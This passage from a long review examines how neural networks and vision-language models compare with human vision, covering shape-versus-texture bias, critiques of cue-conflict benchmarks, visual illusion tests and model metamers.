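| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
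| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher ratio is not due only to fewer texture answers. But accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful cue, fell by 5.5 percentage points.

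Augmentation can also be a confound in comparisons of training methods. A network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels, but SimCLR also uses strong colour distortion and blur. When the researchers trained a network on labels with the same augmentation, its shape bias was 40.4%, so the absence of labels probably did not cause SimCLR's higher shape bias. Replacing convolution with local attention made little difference to shape bias (20.2% compared with 23.2%).

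Hermann and colleagues found that networks that prefer texture can still represent shape, although it has little influence on their answers to cue-conflict images. They trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or texture category of these images from a network's activations. The classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6% from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 6.25% for guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to identify in the layers just before the output.

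### More recent networks

Training on images with captions has narrowed the gap in shape bias between networks and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used the original cue-conflict images to test vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, which supplied the image network in many of them, had a shape bias of about 60%. The only models known to reach human levels of shape bias were classifiers built from image generators.

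The researchers could also move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt. A shape bias measured with one neutral question therefore partly reflects how that question is worded.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current open models on seven other conflicts, with ten human answers for every image. The conflict closest to shape against texture combines the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. Asking explicitly for the coarse object raised the models' figures by only 7 to 12 points. When a word was printed across a picture of something else, however, a prompt raised Gemma-4-12B's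 choice of the word from 6.6% to 98.7%.

Coarse structure is not the same as shape, since a blurred photograph also keeps large patches of colour. But the results suggest that current models still weigh visual cues differently from people and from one another. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) finds that networks trained on labels alone still tend to follow texture on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of small pictures. It also reports that adding language guidance during training shifted the networks towards shape.

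### Faults in the images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three objections to the original experiment. The textures contain small shapes, they cover the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

The objection about small shapes is well founded. Skin and fur are easy to photograph as textures, but cars and bottles have no comparable surface, so for such categories Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many objects of the same kind side by side. A "clock texture" shows many clocks, and a network that labels it "clock" may be responding to the shape of a dial. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports statistical signs that the supposed texture cues also contain shape. Networks' accuracy on these cues was correlated with their accuracy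 on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain no texture.

The original filled-outline control confined the texture to the object. The networks then preferred texture less strongly, so the textured background may have added to the effect. The control does not show how much, because cutting a texture to an outline also removes the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes.

There is less evidence about the icons. People who were told to choose the texture still often chose the shape, which would be surprising if the icons had swayed them only when they were unsure. But those people used the same icons, so the control cannot rule out that the icons influenced their choices. An experiment in which two groups saw the same images, but one chose from icons and the other from words, would show whether the icons matter.

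Kim and colleagues found a more serious problem with the human results when they asked people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. In the original study, people had recognised almost all the texture photographs before style transfer, so style transfer probably made the textures harder to recognise. Someone who cannot tell that a pattern is meant to be elephant skin is unlikely to answer "elephant". The human shape bias of 96% therefore reflects the quality of the images as well as a preference for shape.

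### Faults in the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers and another with 80% and 20%, both of which have a shape bias of 80%. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse. When the researchers stored the weights of several ResNets with progressively fewer bits, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell while their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. If shape bias were the only measure, damaging a network would appear to make it more human-like.

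The measured shape bias also depends on which categories are considered. When Kim and colleagues counted a network's first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, convolutional networks on average gave the shape answer for 4% of the images and the texture answer for 21%. When they considered only the benchmark's preselected categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all categories and 40% with the restricted set. Restricting the categories therefore makes the networks look less biased towards texture, unlike the fault with the background.

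### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues also object that a cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, but not how much the network needs each cue to recognise an ordinary photograph.

Suppose a network recognises an object by adding up evidence. Texture contributes four points, shape contributes three, and recognition requires two. On cue-conflict images texture always wins, so the shape bias is 0%. But if a researcher removes the texture from an ordinary photograph, the three points from shape are still enough, and accuracy does not fall. This network has a complete preference for texture but no reliance on it. If recognition required four points, the network would fail without texture, but its preference on cue-conflict images would be the same.

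To measure how much networks rely on colour, texture and shape, Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They removed colour by converting the photographs to grey, and reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

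Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose from written category names or clicked "not clear". No one saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
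| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the experimenters reduced texture in its images, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

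The result held in 88.0% of ImageNet's categories, where shuffling the pieces lowered ResNet-50's performance more than the filter did. The exceptions included corn, zebra and spider's web, which have distinctive patterns. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour, so the features a network relies on also depend on what it has to classify.

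But the table also contains evidence for the older claim. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore relied on texture much more than people did, even if it relied even more on local shape.

### How much damage is equal damage?

Comparing the accuracy the network loses from shuffling with the accuracy it loses from filtering assumes that the two manipulations are about equally strong, but they were not by Burgert and colleagues' own measures. With nearly the same filter settings, filtering left about half of the measured texture and about 80% of the measured shape. Shuffling in a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removes more of the shape than filtering removes of the texture.

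Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing them onto the original picture without moving its pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after real shuffling, so about half of the loss occurred without any rearrangement. The false edges affected ConvNeXtV2 much less. It kept 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling. The lines interrupt real contours a little, so some of their effect may come from disrupting shape.

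A 6 × 6 shuffle also disrupts the overall arrangement more than a 3 × 3 shuffle does, so the drop from 83% to 28% cannot come from the loss of local shape alone.

The choice of photographs favoured ResNet-50, because the experimenters mostly took images that a trained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These images probably contain strong versions of the cues it uses, possibly several at once, so removing one cue may do less harm than in a typical photograph. The basic ResNet-50 was also trained differently from the usual one, on crops covering at least 30% of the image instead of at least 8%. The results of Hermann and colleagues suggest that this would make it rely somewhat less on texture.

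These faults affect comparisons differently. Testing whether a network relies more on shape or on texture requires matching two unlike manipulations. Testing whether it relies on texture more than people do avoids that problem, because people and the network saw the same filtered pictures. The choice of photographs could still bias this second comparison, but selecting images that suit ResNet-50 should narrow the gap between the network and people.

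### Matching the damage

In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two manipulations on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, without using any of the networks under test. From the unaltered pictures they then calculated the combination of measurements that best separated the 16 categories. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage done by a manipulation is

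damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The researchers blurred the pictures at many strengths to reduce texture. They also applied many strengths of grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly and avoids the false edges that shuffling creates. They then compared each network's accuracy at similar levels of damage.

All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

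The new manipulations, rather than the matching of damage, may have reversed the result. Before any matching, with one representative setting of each, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Of the other four convolutional networks, all but EfficientNet also lost more to blur. Separating the two explanations would require applying the new scale to the old filter and shuffling.

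The scale measures category information in the chosen description of the pictures, which may differ from what a network or a person can use. The researchers also fitted it, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures on which they calculated J. This probably makes the original categories look better separated than they are, so that part of the measured damage is just departure from those exact pictures. Blur also weakens contours as well as texture. By one of the study's measures, only 57% of the original edge structure remained.

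Vision transformers were generally more robust to both manipulations. With the representative settings, they kept an average of 83.6% of their accuracy under blur, compared with 68.3% for the convolutional networks. Their activations also remained better at predicting brain scans of people who had viewed the original photographs. The study did not test whether people could recognise the altered pictures, so it cannot show whether people rely on texture less than these networks do.

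### Showing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues had published a different remedy in March 2026. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. The shape images are white contours on black. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object, so they contain no outline. Ten categories, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten others, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive texture. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

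The score uses the position of the correct category in the network's ranking of all its categories. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 1/2 and a correct hundredth choice as 1/100. Averaging these values gives one sensitivity for shape and one for texture, and

texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. Networks from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, trained on far larger datasets, showed a consistent preference for shape, although most of the OpenCLIP networks had shown no clear preference on cue-conflict images.

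The separate sensitivities are an improvement because they show whether a network has gained one ability or lost another. In the experiment with fewer bits, both sensitivities fell. But the word "preference" is misleading, because no image contains a conflict between shape and texture. The number compares how well a network recognises contours of hourglasses with how well it recognises patches of strawberries. In the example with points, the network would recognise both equally well and still follow texture in every conflict.

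The 0.49 also depends on the categories, and would have been lower if the researchers had chosen harder textures. All the convolutional networks they tested averaged 46% accuracy on the shapes and 63% on the textures, so the two were not evenly balanced. The researchers validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for different training methods, such as a greater preference for shape after training meant to encourage it. That is weak evidence if the expectations are in question. For example, they expected adversarial training to have no effect on the preference, but tests with cue-conflict images show a clear shift towards shape. The comparison does not prove that the expectation was right.

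### Which findings held up

The finding that has held up best is that older networks trained on ImageNet follow texture more often than people do when shape and texture conflict. It appeared in several experimental designs and, more weakly, without style transfer. The size of the difference is uncertain because people had trouble recognizing the textures and the networks were given too much texture. The human preference for shape may well be real but smaller than the 96% figure suggests.

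The claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature has not held up. Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected it when they traced the preference to the training images, so their findings and those of Burgert and colleagues conflict less than the two papers' titles do. The case for a link between shape bias and robustness has also weakened. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which stylised training may have made networks more robust regardless of their shape bias.

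It is still unclear whether a standard ResNet-50 relies more on shape or on texture in ordinary photographs. Tests that shuffled or filtered images gave the opposite result from tests that distorted or blurred them. There may be no general answer, because "shape" covers everything from the curve of a claw to the arrangement of a whole body, and each manipulation removes a different part of it.

Observation alone would probably not have established the original effect, because shape and texture rarely conflict in ordinary photographs. The pictures of wheels and windows had led researchers towards the wrong conclusion. Brain scores did not reveal the effect either. CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of the three related networks that Hermann and colleagues tested, but its shape bias was 20.3%, compared with 36.7% for CORnet-R. The success of BagNets on unaltered photographs was one reason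 to suspect the effect. It showed that small details can be enough to classify ImageNet images, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses them.

In a cue-conflict image that combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, the skin continues into the background. This fault in the experiment is visible, but to find out whether it changes a network's answer, researchers have to remake the image with the skin only on the cat.

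## Classic perception experiments run on networks

Psychologists have studied human vision for more than a century by altering pictures. They have found, for example, that arrowheads change how long a line looks and that people perceive a partly hidden square as whole. Researchers have to adapt these experiments for networks. They can ask a person which of two lines looks longer, but a network trained on ImageNet outputs only scores for 1,000 categories, none of which describes relative length.

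### Adapting an experiment to a network

MindSet, the toolbox by Biscione and colleagues, contains images for 30 well-established findings about human vision and code for three methods of testing networks with them. In the simplest method, the experimenter shows the network altered pictures of categories it has learned, such as an aeroplane drawn in dots, and counts the correct answers in its ordinary output.

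Other experiments compare the activations that two images produce in the same layer. If a and b are the two lists of activations, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional to each other. One use is to test for amodal completion, the human tendency to perceive a partly covered object as complete. One picture shows a square and a disc side by side. In another, the disc covers part of the square. In a control picture, the same part of the square is missing but nothing covers it. People searching among whole squares find the notched square quickly when it stands alone, and more slowly when a disc fills the notch, because it then looks like one more whole square. A network with amodal completion should therefore represent the covered square as more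 similar to the whole one than the notched square is.

To study one element of a picture, such as the length of a line, researchers train a decoder. A decoder is a small network, often a single layer, that predicts a property from the activations of a larger network whose weights stay frozen.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion from picture to prediction

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with outward-pointing fins at its ends looks longer than an equally long line whose fins fold back over it. To test a network for it, the experimenter first makes several thousand training pictures, each with a line and some loose fins scattered elsewhere on the canvas. The length and position of the line vary, and so does the angle of the fins. For each layer, a decoder learns to estimate the length of the line from a weighted sum of the activations, much as Brain-Score's regressions predict a neuron's response.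 Because the training pictures contain fins, the decoder has to learn to ignore them. The experimenter then attaches the fins to the line and calculates

error = (estimated length − true length) / true length

Suppose the line is 100 pixels long, and the decoder estimates 106 pixels with outward fins and 95 with inward ones. The errors are +6% and −5%, in the same directions as people's. Estimates of 106 and 100 would also differ, but that difference could have a trivial cause. Outward fins extend beyond the ends of the line, so a decoder that measured the width of the whole figure would overestimate the line's length. It would not underestimate a line with inward fins, because these do not change the width. Predicting both errors is therefore a stricter test than predicting only a difference. The human illusion also grows as the angle of the fins becomes sharper, so a further prediction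 is that the decoder's errors will grow too.

### Fifteen networks and nine experiments

In the March 2026 version, Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the 30 findings. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, and two of them were the highest ranked on Brain-Score at the time.

| Experiment | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodal completion | Perceive a partly covered shape as whole | Mostly human-like, but the effect is very small |
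| Non-accidental properties | Notice the straightening of a curve more than a change in how curved it is | Human-like in the layer with the largest effect, with little difference in most others |
| Splitting an object | Find an object more like the original if it is split at a natural joint | Human-like in many networks, more clearly for unfamiliar shapes |
| Jastrow illusion | See the lower of two identical stacked arcs as longer | Mostly in the human direction, but some estimates are ten times the true size |
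| Ebbinghaus illusion | See a circle as larger among small circles than among big ones | Mixed |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | See a line as longer with outward fins | Absent in most networks |
| Relations between parts | Notice a changed relation more than a mere shift in position | Not human-like |
| Depth in line drawings | Tell figures apart more easily if they look three-dimensional | Not human-like, and reversed in some networks |
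| Degraded drawings | Recognise over 90% | Much less accurate |

The main results come from whichever layer of each network showed the largest difference between conditions. Brain-Score similarly uses the layer that best predicts the neurons' responses. But a network with many layers has many chances to produce a difference by accident. If each of 50 independent layers had a 5% chance of a human-like result, at least one would have it 92% of the time. Layers are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but testing many layers still makes an accidental result more likely. Biscione and colleagues acknowledge that the single best layer is uninformative, and their results for all layers weaken several of the apparent successes. In one network, signs of amodal completion appeared in early layers and vanished in later ones. Significance tests do not help much, because with thousands of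 images even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

The networks' failure to show the Müller-Lyer illusion is also uncertain. Many of the decoders failed completely on the test pictures, and some in the illusion experiments even gave negative sizes. If a decoder cannot measure the line, we cannot use it to determine whether the network has the illusion. Biscione and colleagues suggest that the decoders may have been too simple or not trained enough. One large transformer, whose decoders gave more reasonable estimates, produced both human-like errors in its middle layers.

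The degraded drawings do not have this problem, because the networks classified them using their own categories. The experimenters used line drawings, silhouettes, dotted outlines and shapes filled with short strokes or repeated characters, and counted a response as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. The networks did best on the plain drawings and silhouettes, but still did much worse than people.

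### Parts and whole shapes

Older experiments had found similarly mixed results. Jacob and colleagues (2021), whose results Biscione and colleagues summarise, ran a series of perception tests on VGG-16, a convolutional network. Its later layers showed an effect resembling Weber's law, under which the smallest change people notice is a fixed proportion of the original. The effect appeared for line length but not reliably for brightness. The network showed no amodal completion, no preference for natural parts and no benefit from depth cues. Networks trained on faces did show a version of the Thatcher effect, in which upside-down eyes and mouths look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice when the whole face is upside down.

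Baker and colleagues (2018) found that convolutional networks rely more on local features than on overall shape. Baker and Elder later tested this by cutting silhouettes of objects in two and flipping the top half, so that a bear's head, for example, faced its tail. This keeps most of the local outline but makes the arrangement wrong. People recognised far fewer of these figures than of the originals, while networks did about equally well on both, even after training intended to make them use shape. A network can therefore show a high shape bias on cue-conflict images and still ignore how the parts of a shape fit together.

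The experiment on relations between parts uses simple line figures. In one altered version, a single part moves, for example from above its neighbour to below it. In the other, the part and its neighbour move together, which changes more of the drawing but keeps their relation. People confuse the second version with the original more often. Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that two standard convolutional networks treated both changes as about equally large, and that explicit training on relations did not make networks sensitive to them. In newer tests by Biscione and colleagues, networks often treated the changed relation as the smaller change. A position-by-position comparison of the drawings would give the same result, since less of the drawing moves in the first version.

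### Tests for patients, given to vision-language models

Experimenters can question a vision-language model directly, so they don't need a decoder. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* describes how Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave such models tests that a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. Their study, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with healthy adults on 51 tests, 22 of them made with MindSet. Each model scored more than two standard deviations below the healthy average, the threshold at which a patient counts as impaired, on 16 to 18 of the 50 tests that allowed this comparison.

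The models recognised familiar objects at least as well as people did, even from outlines. They did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar blobs and separating overlapping shapes. This pattern is extremely rare in people. Storrs suggests that the training data contain many named objects but few captions that give the exact size or position of a line. That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by training a model with more such captions.

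The three models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on some of these abilities. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people. The human answers came from the shape and texture experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people saw each picture only briefly, so the models' lead may partly reflect the time limit. Only four models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency between people, and the other 30 that were more accurate than people fell below it.

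The same study included three other tests of grouping, such as picking the odd one out of three coloured marks. A model's rank on one test poorly predicted its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. A model that groups colours as people do may therefore group objects quite differently from people.

### Illusions that a model may have read about

Famous illusions and their explanations are widely available online, so a model may give the right answer without using the picture. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with altered versions of 27 illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, the two central circles are the same size but look different. They also made pictures in which the things being compared actually differed, and matched controls without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. They asked both whether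 the two things were the same and whether they were different, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 almost always kept the answer that was right for the famous version. To separate the effect of the illusion from general difficulty noticing changes, Sun and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy on illusions by the drop on controls. For GPT-5 the ratio is 1.97 (87.3/44.3), which they interpret as memory overriding vision. For Claude Opus 4.1 it is 1.01, and they infer that memory and vision compete.

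The comparison with the controls shows that GPT-5 had more trouble when the picture resembled a famous illusion. It is less certain that memory was the cause. GPT-5 was also wrong on nearly half of the altered controls, and its accuracy on them fell as the alteration became stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to notice. When the experimenters told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on altered size illusions but fell by 84 on the originals. Sun and colleagues take the rise as evidence that memory had suppressed a visual ability. But the results would be much the same if GPT-5 had merely switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different".

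In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (November 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 25 illusions in new colours and layouts, along with versions that reversed the elements causing the illusion and controls that omitted them. When he asked which line or shape was *actually* larger, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When he asked which *looked* larger, the illusory answers returned, even after he had told the model the truth. On the Müller-Lyer figures, whenever Sonnet named one of the two lines, it named the one that looks longer to people, and its choice changed when he reversed the fins.

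Both models usually detected a real difference of 10% on the controls, and Sonnet did so almost every time. This suggests that simple size comparison is no longer a general weakness. But Watanabe did not combine a real difference with the elements that cause the illusion, the condition in which GPT-5 failed. He also did not test people.

Reversing the fins rules out a memorised answer such as "the top line", but not a memorised rule such as "outward fins make a line look longer", which appears in textbooks on perception. Some answers did not depend on the illusion being present. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle that is not drawn, because notched discs seem to mark its corners. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle for people, the models still reported one at least 90% of the time.

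A little-known illusion makes memory a less likely explanation. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of eleven dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The average choice of the 131 human participants fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and five vision-language models erred in the same direction. None of the models asked to name the illusion could do so.

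The researchers then examined one of the five, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, in more detail. A simple decoder could identify the correct dot from the output of the model's image network with an average error of 0.7 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top. The digit 1 was the most likely answer in the middle layers of its language model, but 5 replaced it in the late layers. The image network's output therefore contained the information needed, and the error apparently arose later, when the model turned that information into an answer.

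However, the comparison with people and the analysis of the language model both relied on a picture whose correct answer is the top dot, which weakens this evidence. Any error moves the answer downwards, as in people, and so does a preference for the middle of the column. A layer biased towards the digit 1 regardless of the picture would also appear to have found the right answer. Watanabe and colleagues recommend new pictures in which the correct dot is in the middle.

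### What a failure can mean

A network may fail a perception experiment because it works differently from human vision, but also because the pictures are unfamiliar, the readout is poor or the comparison is unfair. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, recommend that researchers

- isolate the property they want to study from other differences between the two systems;
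- make the experimental conditions as equal as possible;
- distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary;
- test whether a result holds for other images and tasks;
- avoid assuming that a machine must solve a task as a person would.

In earlier experiments, convolutional networks were poor at learning to judge whether two shapes are the same. A version with an attention mechanism did better, and the experimenters concluded that feedback of the kind found in the brain was probably important. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback, first on ImageNet and then on 28,000 examples of each of 23 visual reasoning problems. It reached high accuracy on all of them, including the same-different problems, so the lack of feedback did not explain the earlier failure. Biscione and colleagues add that networks still often fail when the test shapes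 look unlike the training shapes, whereas people can do the task without any training.

Comparisons between people and networks also need similar test conditions. People bring a lifetime of visual experience to a test, and an experimenter may show them a picture for only a fraction of a second, a limit that has no direct equivalent in most networks. Funke and colleagues re-examined one reported difference in object recognition and found that it disappeared when they made the conditions more comparable.

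Unfamiliarity with a type of picture is a less convincing excuse for a network's failure. Biscione and colleagues cite a study of a child who recognised line drawings without having seen any before. A network claimed to recognise objects as people do should therefore also cope with new kinds of picture. Training the network on drawings may raise its score but would make the test less informative. Some of the 15 networks may already have been trained on drawings, since their training data included huge collections from the internet.

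The readout can produce a false success as easily as a false failure. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, point out that the retina already contains all the information that the rest of the visual system uses. A powerful enough decoder could therefore recognise objects from the retina's signals, but that would not make the retina a good model of object recognition. A simple decoder reduces this risk but is more likely to miss information that later layers could extract. Experimenters should at least report whether the result holds with a different decoder, layer or similarity measure.

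*CueClash* (November 2026) shows how extra conditions can locate a failure in a model that answers in words. The test asks about the three-dimensional arrangement of objects in pictures whose flat layout is sometimes misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when the layout suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. When the experimenters supplied the objects' coordinates as text, accuracy rose to 96% and the gap shrank to 5 points. The model could evidently reason about positions in space, so most of its errors probably came from working out those positions from the picture.

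Successes need the same scrutiny, because a high score does not show how a network solved a task. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among other lines. It got 99.95% right, compared with 88% for people, who are thought to do this by following the contour. When the pictures were changed without retraining the network, it still did well with curved outlines and extra corners, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or colour. A BagNet limited to patches of 33 × 33 pixels, too small to follow a whole contour, got close to 90% of the original pictures right, largely by detecting the ends of short lines. The ResNet-50 did not seem to depend on the same clue, since it still did well on pictures that the BagNet got wrong, so the BagNet did not show how the ResNet-50 solved the task.

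Sometimes biology alone rules out a mechanism shared by humans and networks. In the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture seems to turn. Other researchers reproduced the effect in an artificial network, but Funke and colleagues note that the human illusion requires small eye movements or blinks, which the network did not have. The same objection applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5. With extended reasoning, it named the predicted direction of rotation in 99% of the answers that gave a direction.

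### From a failure to a better model

Supporters of networks complain that listing a model's failures does not show how to improve it. Lampinen made a similar point when he asked Bowers why critics do not add what is missing. The complaint is fair for some of these experiments. Psychologists have no agreed explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, so it is not obvious what to change in a network that does not show it. Insensitivity to relations between parts is a clearer fault, but training on relations, the obvious solution, did not fix it.

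Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that simpler experiments can suggest how to fix a model. They tested three models on ten properties of early human vision, such as how a background pattern makes a similar pattern harder to see. Vision scientists have models of these effects in which each step has a known role, so the form of an error suggests which step is missing or wrong. The tested model that behaved most like people had a structure taken from classical vision science. The other two had learned their settings from human ratings of distorted images or from dividing scenes into regions. The result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because researchers had designed the classical mechanisms to explain effects like these.

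Even without a theory, an experiment can narrow the search for the cause of an error. If the analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-32B is right, a better image network would not remove the model's error, because the image network's output already contains the correct angle. An engineer would do better to work on the late layers of the language model. An accuracy score on the dots could not have shown which of these two repairs to try.

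## Test images computed from the models themselves

Cue-conflict images and visual illusions start from a person's idea about what might matter, such as texture or the fins on a line. Researchers can also use a program to search for the images most likely to expose a faulty model. As in feature visualisation, the program usually starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step towards a goal.

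### Images that a network treats like a photograph

Two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look identical, because they excite the eye's colour receptors equally. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, computed metamers for networks, extending a conference paper that Feather and others had published in 2019. They recorded the activations A that a photograph produced in one layer. Starting from noise, they then changed an image over 24,000 steps to minimise

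‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ stands for the new image's activations in that layer. The value is 0 if the two match exactly. Because each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, an image that matches at one layer also matches at every later layer, and the network gives it the same label as the photograph. The earlier layers may respond quite differently. A metamer therefore shows what the network has discarded by that point. If it discards only what people also ignore when they name an object, people should still recognise the metamer.

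The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 icons.

For all ten standard networks, metamers from the early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to chance for the last layers, whose metamers often looked like noise. The first five networks included those ranked first, second and fourth at predicting brain recordings when the experiments began. The other five were trained on larger datasets.

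Feather and colleagues then tested possible causes. Self-supervised networks gave similar results, which ruled out labels as the cause. Training on Stylized-ImageNet made no difference, which ruled out texture bias. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs.

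Changing a network's design also made its metamers more recognisable. Convolutional networks usually shrink their feature maps without smoothing them first, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. A version of AlexNet that smoothed first had much more recognisable metamers in its middle layers, though not in its last ones. Another version, with a first stage modelled on V1, resisted adversarial images as well as the smoothed version did, but its metamers were less recognisable.

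Across 26 networks, Brain-Score's scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the networks' metamers. A sample of that size could miss a moderate correlation, but the benchmark evidently did not measure most of this variation between networks.

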